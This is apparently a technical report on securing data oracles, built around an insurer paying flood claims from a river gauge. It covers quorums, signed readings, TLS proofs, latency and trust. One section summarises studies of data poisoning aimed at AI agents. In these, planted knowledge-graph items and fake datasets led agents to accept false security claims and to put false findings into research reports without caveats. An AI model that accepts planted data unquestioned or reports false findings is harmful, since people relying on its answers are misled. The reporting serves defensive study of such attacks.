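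Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026) reports that technicians from Météo-France, the national weather service, examined the data and inspected the station. The service then filed a complaint with the airport police. It told DL News that the complaint was based partly on "physical findings regarding one of our instruments". Weather enthusiasts suspected a hairdryer or a lighter, but in late April the investigation was still open and nobody had confirmed the cause.

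Seven nodes querying Météo-France would all have received 22°C. A second sensor would have been far more useful, because no other station in the area recorded the spike of 15 April, according to the analytics firm Bubblemaps. Polymarket switched to a sensor at Le Bourget airport, which is still a single instrument.

The betting rule also made tampering easier. It used the day's highest temperature, so a brief spike was enough to change the result. An insurer that pays as soon as one reading exceeds 6.0 m has the same problem.

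### AI agents that accept false data

Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, tested whether AI agents question false data from a tool they normally rely on. The tool searched a knowledge graph, a database of items and the links between them. This one described a large body of software and had about 42 million items. The main experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers invented three linked items: a function that receives a user's request, one that removes anything dangerous from it, and one that passes it to a database. The second function did not exist anywhere in the software.
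2. They gave an agent a tool that returned these items. They asked it whether the software was protected against SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in a request.
3. The agent called the tool, read the result and answered yes or no.

Without the false items, an agent had said it couldn't confirm any protection. When the items were included, nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accepted the protection as real in all 269 valid trials. Six of those answers included caveats, but the researchers judged them irrelevant to whether the data was genuine. The tool in this test returned the same reply to every query, but results were much the same when the tool searched a real database.

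The wording of the question made a large difference. When the researchers asked for a general analysis of the function's security, acceptance fell to 3%, 7% and 55% for the three models. An automatic payment usually depends on a yes-or-no question, so the earlier, higher figure is probably the better guide for the insurer.

The quality of the forgery also mattered. No model accepted a function called "hack_sanitize_v2", and models usually rejected planted examples of obviously unsafe code. A false river level of 6.9 m would have no such obvious sign of forgery.

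Instructing the models to verify every tool response independently and to treat all outside data as possibly compromised had no measurable effect. The models referred to these instructions in their reasoning but still accepted the false data. An agent with only one tool has little to verify its data against, so better reasoning alone might not have helped.

Asking the models to review their answers critically worked no better, because it produced doubts about genuine data exactly as often as about false data. The models detected the forgery in 97% to 100% of trials when the researchers asked whether an attacker could have planted the particular function, but a defender would already have to know what to look for to ask that question.

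A second source of evidence worked without such a hint. The researchers gave three models another tool that searched the software's actual code, where the invented function was missing. With this tool, two models never simply accepted the false data, and the third simply accepted it in two of eight valid trials. The test was small, and the contradiction between the sources was unusually clear.

Past records helped less. When an attacker changed the details of an existing item instead of adding a new one, models accepted the change as an ordinary update at least 96.6% of the time, even with the old and new versions side by side. River levels change constantly, so a model would probably treat a false rise as ordinary too.

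Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend giving agents' tools read-only access to the database, since the connection they studied also let its users change the data. This closes the easiest route for an attacker, but it doesn't prevent tampering by an administrator or through the system that loads new data. The study did not compare the agents with people, who might have believed the same records too.

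### Poisoned datasets in AI research

An agent that searches for its own data can choose a false source even when the true one is intact. Gyevnár, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested this in *Distributed Denial of Science* (July 2026) with three research agents: Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI.

The researchers copied real datasets on five topics, such as hiring discrimination and the safety of self-driving cars. They altered the copies to support a false conclusion, added misleading descriptions, and uploaded them to four data-sharing sites. The copies were private, but the researchers modified the sites' replies so that the copies appeared to the agents as ordinary public datasets. One researcher prepared the false data and another wrote the research questions, which never mentioned a dataset.

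The agents downloaded the false dataset in 84% of 450 runs. In 49.6% of runs, its false findings reached the final report without any caveat or warning. Gemini CLI failed this way in 62% of its runs, Claude Code in 55% and Codex in 31%. The agents flagged a problem in only 27 runs, and in 23 of those they attributed it to an honest error.

Having the genuine data as well didn't always help. Some agents repeated criticisms of the original dataset from the false one's description, and one agent wrongly claimed that the false study had been pre-registered.

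The researchers then tested two defences in another 450 runs, divided equally between them and a baseline. One told the agent to act as a careful, critical scientist. The other added an audit with five checks:

- whether credible papers use the dataset
- whether it has signs of a good reputation, such as downloads
- whether its statistics look odd
- whether it agrees with related datasets
- whether someone may have manipulated it

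| Defence | False findings in the report, with or without caveats | Problem flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 8% |
| Critical scientist | 55% | 31% |
| Critical scientist and audit | 9% | 77% |

False findings got through without a caveat or warning in 17% of runs with the critical scientist alone, and in none with the audit. But the audit wrongly advised against genuine datasets in three cases.

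Disagreement with related datasets was the best predictor of a high risk rating, followed by odd statistics. These are the checks the agents relied on most, which may not be the most accurate ones. Still, the finding fits the result from *Oracle Poisoning* that agents question false data much more effectively when they have something to compare it with. Comparison would be harder if an attacker altered the original dataset, because honest copies made afterwards would repeat the error.

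### Comparing several sources

The insurer could use three gauges on the same river. Its seven nodes would query all three and apply the five-of-seven rule to each gauge separately. The system would then compare the three accepted levels. The nodes already protect the readings in transit, and this comparison would also protect against tampering with any one gauge.

Unlike replies from one gauge, the three levels won't normally match. Suppose the upstream gauge usually reads 0.8 to 1.2 m higher than the one at Mill Bridge. If it now reads 5.1 m, the level at Mill Bridge should be between 3.9 and 4.3 m, and a reported 6.9 m is 2.6 m above that range. With only two gauges, the system can detect that something is wrong but can't identify which reading is false. A third gauge can show which one it is if an attacker has reached only one of them.

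Sources that draw on the same origin count as one source, like the three weather-data companies that bought from the same reseller. Separate gauges can also share a weak point if one agency's server publishes all their readings.

Comparing gauges can also delay a valid claim when the event is real but local. Debris caught under the bridge, for example, could raise the water there and nowhere else. A person should check such cases, and the policy should list in advance the other gauges that count as evidence.

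### What signatures and TLS proofs show

A gauge operator can use a private key to sign each level together with its station and time. The nodes check the signature with the matching public key, which they need to get in advance. If they download the public key from the gauge's domain along with the reading, an attacker who has taken over the domain can supply a different one.

If the private key is stored on the web server, an intruder there can sign false readings. Storing the key inside the gauge protects against that intruder and against a thief at the registrar, but the gauge will still sign a false level if someone lifts the float.

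Few sources sign their data. API3, an oracle company, offers software that lets data owners publish directly to blockchains. Caldarelli (2025) points out in *Can Artificial Intelligence solve the blockchain oracle problem?* that nobody can force them to do so, and that publishing directly doesn't rule out errors or manipulation.

TLS lets a client check where a reply came from but, unlike a signature, doesn't let the client prove it to anyone else. The client and the server share the key that protects the reply, so the client could have used that key to make the reply up. This matters if outside operators run the insurer's nodes, because a dishonest operator could report 6.9 m and claim that the gauge's server had sent it.

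Several systems produce proofs that data came over a genuine TLS connection, without any change to the website:

- Town Crier fetches the data inside an enclave, a protected area that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. The TLS connection ends inside the enclave, so even the machine's operating system can't alter the reply. The hardware then certifies which program produced the result.
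- DECO needs no special hardware. The node and a verifier set up the TLS connection together so that neither has the whole key. The node commits to the encrypted reply, which prevents it from substituting another one later. It can then prove a fact about the reply, such as that the level is above 6.0 m, without revealing the rest.
- DECO also has a proxy mode, in which the node's connection passes through the verifier. This is faster, but a route hijack can defeat it. Allen and colleagues recommend the joint method when a lot is at stake.

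Chainlink has built Town Crier and DECO into its products. Among newer systems, TLSNotary uses the joint method and Reclaim uses an improved proxy mode. zkPass normally uses a proxy but switches to the joint method for websites that don't support a proxy.

These proofs protect against dishonest nodes but offer much less protection when an honest node receives false data. If an attacker had a wrongly issued certificate, as in August 2026, an enclave would accept the attacker's server as the gauge's and produce a valid proof of a false reading. Enclaves can also fail. A processor flaw called ÆPIC Leak let attackers forge an enclave's certification using only software.

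Even a perfect proof or signature shows only where the data came from. In Caldarelli's example, a university's signature on an academic record shows that the university issued it, but readers believe the contents because they trust the university. Similarly, to believe the readings from a river gauge, users have to trust the physical device.

### Signed data compared with redundant queries

The table shows which false readings each defence would catch, assuming the signing key is inside the gauge and the other gauges have their own servers, domains and networks.

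| False reading | Seven nodes, five must agree | One node, signed readings | Other gauges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged reply to one node | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Route hijack that reaches every node | No | Yes | Usually |
| Domain taken over at the registrar | No | Yes | Usually |
| Intruder on the web server | No | Yes | Usually |
| Tampered gauge | No | No | Usually |
| Old reading sent again to one node | Yes | Only if the node checks the time | Perhaps |

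If the publisher signs its readings, one node can detect any forgery in transit, which seven nodes cannot do without signatures. Additional nodes then help mainly against withheld or outdated replies. Suppose the river reaches 6.3 m at 10:00, and an attacker who wants to prevent a payment keeps sending one node the signed 09:45 reading of 5.9 m. The signature is valid, and the node can tell from the time that a newer reading is due, but it cannot tell its value.

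With seven nodes, the system can accept the newest correctly signed reading that any of them returns. Only one node has to reach the real gauge, so an attacker who wants to block the payment has to mislead or silence all seven instead of three.

The drawback is that a thief with the signing key has to deceive only one node. The insurer could therefore require five matching signed replies for large payments and accept one for small payments. Two validly signed readings that give different levels for the same time should also raise an alarm, although the operator may have revised the reading.

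### Plausibility limits and delays

A system can reduce the damage from a false source by limiting how much one reading can change its decision. For prices, a common method is the time-weighted average price, or TWAP. If the true price is P and an attacker holds it at P′ for a fraction f of the averaging period, the average is

P + f(P′ − P).

If an attacker doubles a price of $100 for one minute, the 30-minute average rises to only $103.33. To raise the average to $110, the attacker has to keep the price doubled for three minutes, while other traders have a chance to sell at the inflated price. Polymarket adopted this method of averaging prices over time in August 2026 for bets on seven cryptocurrencies, according to *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation* (Carter, 2026).

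The insurer could average the nine readings from the past two hours. If the river is at 4.1 m and the attacker makes the gauge report 6.9 m, seven of the nine readings must be false before the average exceeds 6.0 m. However, a single extreme reading can distort any mean, and here one above 21.2 m would be enough. The system therefore needs to reject readings above a set limit or use the median of the nine readings, which an attacker can control only by falsifying five of them.

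Caldarelli warns that outliers may be correct and that the average may not be the true value. A flash flood that lasts 45 minutes might produce only three readings above 6.0 m. Taking the median would discard them, and people with flooded houses would get nothing.

A limit on the rate of change has a similar weakness. If the system rejects any rise of more than 0.5 m between readings, an attacker can report 4.6, 5.1, 5.6 and 6.1 m and trigger the payment within an hour. The limit delays the attack, which helps only if someone is monitoring the readings.

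A waiting period before payment gives people time to investigate. Members of Infoclimat, a French climate association, flagged the first Paris spike the same evening. A day's delay would let the insurer check other gauges or send someone to the bridge.

None of these limits would catch a small lie near the threshold, such as a reading of 6.1 m when the river is at 5.8 m. The insurer can make that lie less profitable by increasing the payment gradually, from nothing at 5.5 m to the full amount at 6.5 m. The false reading would then raise the payment from 30% to 60% of the full amount, rather than from zero to 100%.

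## What the defence costs in delay, load and trust

Under a k-of-n rule, a system that queries seven nodes can act as soon as k matching replies arrive, without waiting for the slower nodes.

### How long a quorum takes

Suppose each node's reply time follows an exponential distribution with mean m. Most replies are then quick and a few are very slow. If the nodes reply independently and all the replies match, the average wait for k of them is

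T = m · Σ 1/i, summed from i = n − k + 1 to n.

*On the Delay-Storage Trade-off in Content Download from Coded Distributed Storage Systems* (2013) uses this formula for downloading any k of n blocks of data, and *Diversity/Parallelism Trade-off in Distributed Systems with Redundancy* (2020) applies it to computing jobs with redundant tasks.

Each term is the wait for one more reply. While all seven nodes are still working, the next reply takes m/7 on average, because any of the seven may send it. Six nodes are then left, so the following reply takes another m/6, and so on. If m is 100 ms, the insurer waits

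- 100 × (1/7 + 1/6 + 1/5 + 1/4 + 1/3) ≈ 109 ms for five replies
- 109 + 100 × (1/2 + 1) ≈ 259 ms for all seven.

A single node would take 100 ms on average, so the five-of-seven rule adds 9 ms. The rule also makes long waits rarer. A single node takes more than 300 ms about 5% of the time, but the fifth of seven replies arrives that late about 0.4% of the time.

The wait grows when nodes fail or disagree. If an attacker has deceived one node, the system needs replies from five of the other six, which takes 145 ms on average. If the attacker has deceived two, the system needs replies from all five remaining nodes, which takes 228 ms.

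Real reply times don't follow the formula exactly, because no reply can arrive faster than the distance allows. If 60 of the 100 ms were fixed travel time and only the rest varied, five replies would take about 104 ms and all seven about 164 ms. Distance matters more if the insurer puts three nodes in each of two regions and a compulsory seventh in a third. Any five acceptable replies then include at least one from each region, so the system must always wait for a reply from the most distant region.

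### When the nodes also have to agree with one another

The insurer's own system can act once it has five replies, but an oracle network's nodes must also agree with one another. *Delphi* (2024), which presents an agreement protocol for oracle networks, counts four rounds of messages for Chainlink's reporting protocol and three for DORA, a rival protocol. If a message between continents takes 75 ms, four rounds add at least 300 ms, almost three times the wait for the replies.

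In tests with nodes spread over eight regions, the number of rounds affected Delphi's running time much more than the amount of data did. Delphi took a third as long as one competing protocol with 160 nodes, because it needs less computing, but was slower with few nodes, because it uses more rounds. A group as small as the insurer's should therefore choose a protocol with few rounds.

On the Internet Computer, a query that one machine answers alone typically takes 100 to 200 ms. A request that changes a program's data typically takes two to three seconds, according to the Internet Computer's *Query and update call latency*, because the machines must agree on the result, and they produce about one block of agreed results per second. Fetching outside data also requires agreement. In the forum thread *Decreasing HTTP Outcall Latency and Cost*, someone working on the platform hoped to save about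 two rounds, but saw no way to make these requests radically faster while the machines had to agree on the answer.

### What the extra nodes cost Let's Encrypt

Let's Encrypt's main data centre collects the results from its remote nodes, so the nodes do not have to agree among themselves. Birge-Lee and colleagues found that the remote nodes added negligible delay in summer 2020. All the checks ran in parallel, and the remote nodes usually finished before the main data centre, probably because Amazon's cloud has better connections to other networks.

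Traffic was also low. At 20 certificates a second, each remote node exchanged data with the main data centre at about 0.5 Mbps, or roughly 3 kilobytes per certificate. The researchers estimated that a node would cost $100 a month, excluding staff time.

Honest applicants bore more of the cost. The researchers examined 451 million validations from 20 days in September 2020. In 1.2% of them, the main data centre got the right answer but at least one remote node didn't. The causes were as follows:

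- In 52.6% of these cases, the remote node could not look up the domain's address. Most commonly, the domain's name servers held different versions of its records, for example because the owner had just added a new site.
- In 24.3%, the connection failed. Some sites mistook the burst of requests from several places for a flooding attack, and some firewalls admitted only the main data centre. Cheap shared servers sometimes answered one or two requests and then timed out.
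- In 21.1%, the node reached a server but received the wrong content. Some domains had moved to a new host while a name server was still giving out the old address.
- In 2.0%, the link between Let's Encrypt's own machines failed.

The two-of-three rule halved the daily rate of rejected certificates, and many rejected applicants succeeded on a later attempt. By the end of the 20 days, Let's Encrypt had still not issued about 240,000 of the 36.8 million certificates (0.65%) because the nodes disagreed. Some of those applicants had probably only just applied, so the number never issued would have been smaller.

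Let's Encrypt had found many of these problems early by running the remote nodes before letting them affect any decision. It then exempted 99 accounts for a few months, mostly those of large hosting providers that needed time to fix their systems. The insurer could similarly run its seven nodes beside the old single one for a few weeks, and ask the gauge's operator to let the nodes' addresses through its firewall. The insurer would probably have fewer DNS problems than Let's Encrypt, since an established gauge rarely changes its address.

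### Prices and limits on the Internet Computer

When the Internet Computer's 13 machines query a source, the source has 30 seconds to answer and the machines have 60 seconds to produce an agreed result. After that, the request fails.

The newer of the two price formulas in the Internet Computer's *Cycle costs* bases the price on what a request uses. Suppose the insurer sends a 500-byte request and receives 1,500 bytes after 200 ms, and its transform function runs a million instructions and reduces the reply to 100 bytes. With 13 machines, each request would cost about $0.00006. Querying the gauge 96 times a day would cost about $2 a year.

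If just one of the 13 machines sent the request, that price would fall by only about a quarter, since most of the fee doesn't depend on how many machines contact the source. The same request costs 5.6 times as much in a group of 34 machines as in a group of 13, because part of the fee rises with the square and the cube of the group's size.

The older formula, which the platform plans to remove, is still the default. It bases the price on the largest reply the developer allows, which is 2 MB unless the developer sets a lower limit. At 2 MB, a query costs almost 3 cents, nearly 500 times as much as in the example.

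The source's rate limits may matter more than the price. Thirteen simultaneous requests can exceed a source's per-second limit, and a busy program can use up the allowance of other programs that share its IP address ranges. If the source offers access keys with their own quotas, using one avoids sharing an allowance. For data behind a strict limit, the suggested approach on the Internet Computer is to send the request from a single node, but this gives up the protection against a deceived or dishonest node.

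The insurer's seven nodes would send 672 requests a day, a negligible load for almost any server. If each node queried every second instead, they would send more than 600,000 a day.

### How an oracle network updates prices every 50 ms

Some oracle networks are much faster than the agreement times above suggest. Pyth Network supplies market prices to blockchain programs and other customers. According to its *Subscribe to Prices*, customers can receive updates every 50 ms, 200 ms or 1 second, though not every price is available at the fastest rate.

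This is possible because publishers send prices to Pyth continuously, so Pyth doesn't have to fetch one when a customer requests it. Machines called routers calculate the median. Pyth Network's *How Pyth Pro Works* explains that all the routers process one queue of updates in the same order and therefore reach identical results without voting.

Updates sent every 50 ms may still contain an older price if no new one has come in. Pyth recommends that customers also request a timestamp showing when the price was last updated.

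Chainlink offers a similar service, Data Streams, with sub-second data that customers retrieve when they need it. Its older feeds update only after the price has moved by a set percentage or a set time has passed, according to Chainlink's *Decentralized Data Model*. Chainlink's *Data Feeds* lists thresholds from 0.25% to 2% for feeds on Ethereum. An AI system that reads a feed with a 2% threshold may therefore act on a price that differs from the current one by almost 2%, even when every node is honest and online.

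### Repeated actions and exposed keys

Sending 13 copies of a request is harmless if it only reads a river level, but 13 copies of a request to place an order may produce 13 orders. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique number shared by all the copies so that the server carries out the order only once. This works only if the server supports such keys.

A late copy of a command can also undo a newer one. Suppose an AI system controls a floodgate through seven nodes, each of which sends its own copy of every command. The system sets the gate to 40% open and a minute later to 60%. If one copy of the earlier command arrives last, the gate goes back to 40%. The Internet Computer doesn't wait for every copy of a request to finish, so it refuses to send some types of command from all its machines at once.

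The insurer can avoid both problems by using the seven nodes only to read the level. Once they agree on it, one machine makes the payment, with a unique claim number that prevents a second payment.

Access keys are harder to protect when several nodes query the same source. If the gauge's interface requires a key, every node needs a copy, and an intruder on any node can use it to make unauthorised requests. Adding nodes to the quorum makes forgery harder but key theft easier. If each node independently has a 1% chance of a break-in over a year, the chance that the key is exposed rises from 1% with one node to almost 7% with seven.

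The Internet Computer offers groups of machines that run programs inside enclaves, so the machines' operators can't read the keys. A simpler precaution is to use a key that only gives access to the river level. The insurer could also request a separate key for each node, which would let it cancel one key without stopping the other nodes. However, separate keys would make it easier for a hostile source to recognise the nodes.

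### Who and what the insurer has to trust

With seven nodes, the insurer no longer has to trust any one network path or any one machine. It still has to trust the gauge, and it now also depends on the following:

- **Enough of the operators.** Five dishonest operators can forge a level, and three can block one.
- **Whoever admits the nodes.** Someone who can replace five nodes, or lower k to one, doesn't need to attack any of the existing ones.
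- **The shared software.** This includes the transform function and any automatic updates.
- **The machine that combines the replies.** It can report a level that no node sent.

Let's Encrypt's main data centre always had to get the right answer, so the remote nodes could block a certificate from being issued but couldn't obtain one by themselves. The insurer could likewise run one node itself and require that node's agreement. Even if all six outside operators were dishonest, they would need to feed forged data to the insurer's own node to force a payment.

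The number of signatures on a report can be misleading about how many parties the report depends on. On 26 August 2026, Pyth changed the signature requirement for its main price service from 13 of 19 to 3 of 5 (Pyth Network, *How the upgraded Pyth Core works*). An attacker would therefore need to steal ten fewer signing keys.

All five routers that sign prices are independently operated, but every price reaches them through a relay service that one company, Douro Labs, runs. Breaking into that service may be an easier way to make all five sign a false price. An intruder who could alter prices before they entered the queue would cause every router to calculate and sign the same false median. Customers did gain more frequent updates and lower latency, according to Pyth Network's *Pyth Core Upgrade*. A trader may reasonably prefer this arrangement for its speed, but an insurer that can wait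 a minute has less reason to.

### The machine that combines the replies

Suppose each machine has a 1% chance of being taken over in a year, independently of the others. The chance that intruders take over at least five of the insurer's seven nodes is then about two in a billion. But if all seven send their replies to one machine, and the payment program accepts whatever that machine reports, an intruder needs to take over only that machine. The chance of a forgery is then 1%, the same as with a single node.

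Let's Encrypt's main data centre is a combining machine of this kind. It encrypts its connections to the remote nodes, and both ends prove their identity, so an outsider can't pose as a node. Birge-Lee and colleagues explicitly left intruders inside Let's Encrypt's own systems out of their threat model, and their measurements of protection don't apply to such an attack.

Signed reports remove most of this weakness:

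1. Each node has its own private key. It signs the level together with the station, the time and the number of the insurer's request.
2. The combining machine passes on the signed reports themselves.
3. The payment program holds the seven public keys. It pays only if it finds valid signatures from at least five different nodes on the same level, station, time and request number.

An intruder on the combining machine can't change 4.1 m to 6.9 m without making the signatures invalid. The request number also prevents the intruder from reusing reports from last winter's flood. The intruder can still withhold reports, which blocks a payment but can't force one. A second combining machine would help against withholding, and it needs no more trust than the first.

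Chainlink's *Data Streams Architecture* follows this pattern, with a separate network that only stores and delivers the signed reports. Pyth's routers combine all their prices into one short fingerprint and sign it. A delivery server called Hermes collects the signatures, and a blockchain program checks that there are enough signatures and that the price matches the fingerprint.

This protection is easy to lose when the customer is an AI system outside a blockchain. Pyth also offers such customers an unsigned format, but those who use it have to trust the delivery server completely. The insurer should check the signatures in the payment program itself, because an intruder on any machine between the check and the payment could change the level.

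### Choosing between one node, three of five and five of seven

Suppose the insurer uses the gauge's readings for two kinds of decision. Its website, which sells new flood cover, has 50 ms to check whether the river is already too high. Its claims system can wait a minute before paying a claim.

The table assumes exponentially distributed reply times with a mean of 100 ms. For the one-minute row, it also assumes each node is down 2% of the time, independently of the others. The monthly cost is based on the estimate for Let's Encrypt's nodes, which is probably too high for a single gauge.

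| | One node | Three of five | Five of seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait when all nodes work | 100 ms | 78 ms | 109 ms |
| Answer within 50 ms | 39% | 31% | 9% |
| Answer within a minute | 98% | 99.99% | 99.97% |
| Nodes an attacker must deceive | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Nodes an attacker must silence to block an answer | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Monthly cost | $100 | $500 | $700 |

For claims, five of seven is the best choice. The system has a minute, so the average wait doesn't matter. Five of seven costs $200 a month more than three of five, but an attacker has to deceive two more nodes. Blocking an answer takes three nodes under either rule. The system could allow 20 seconds per attempt, try three times, and then pass the claim to a person. If the gauge is offline, all three designs fail, regardless of the percentages in the table.

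None of the three designs can answer the website in time if the nodes wait until a customer arrives to query the gauge. Even a single node would miss the limit 61% of the time. The nodes should query the gauge in advance, as Pyth's publishers send prices in advance, and the website should read the last level that five of them agreed on. The gauge publishes every 15 minutes, so a stored level is usually as good as a new one. If the stored level is more than 20 minutes old, the website should stop selling cover until the nodes agree again.

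Stored answers don't suit data that change within a second, such as market prices. If no service streams the data, the operator can move the nodes closer to the source. With a mean reply time of 10 ms, the first three of five replies would arrive in about 8 ms on average. But nodes that close together are less independent, so the operator should also limit how much money a single decision can move.
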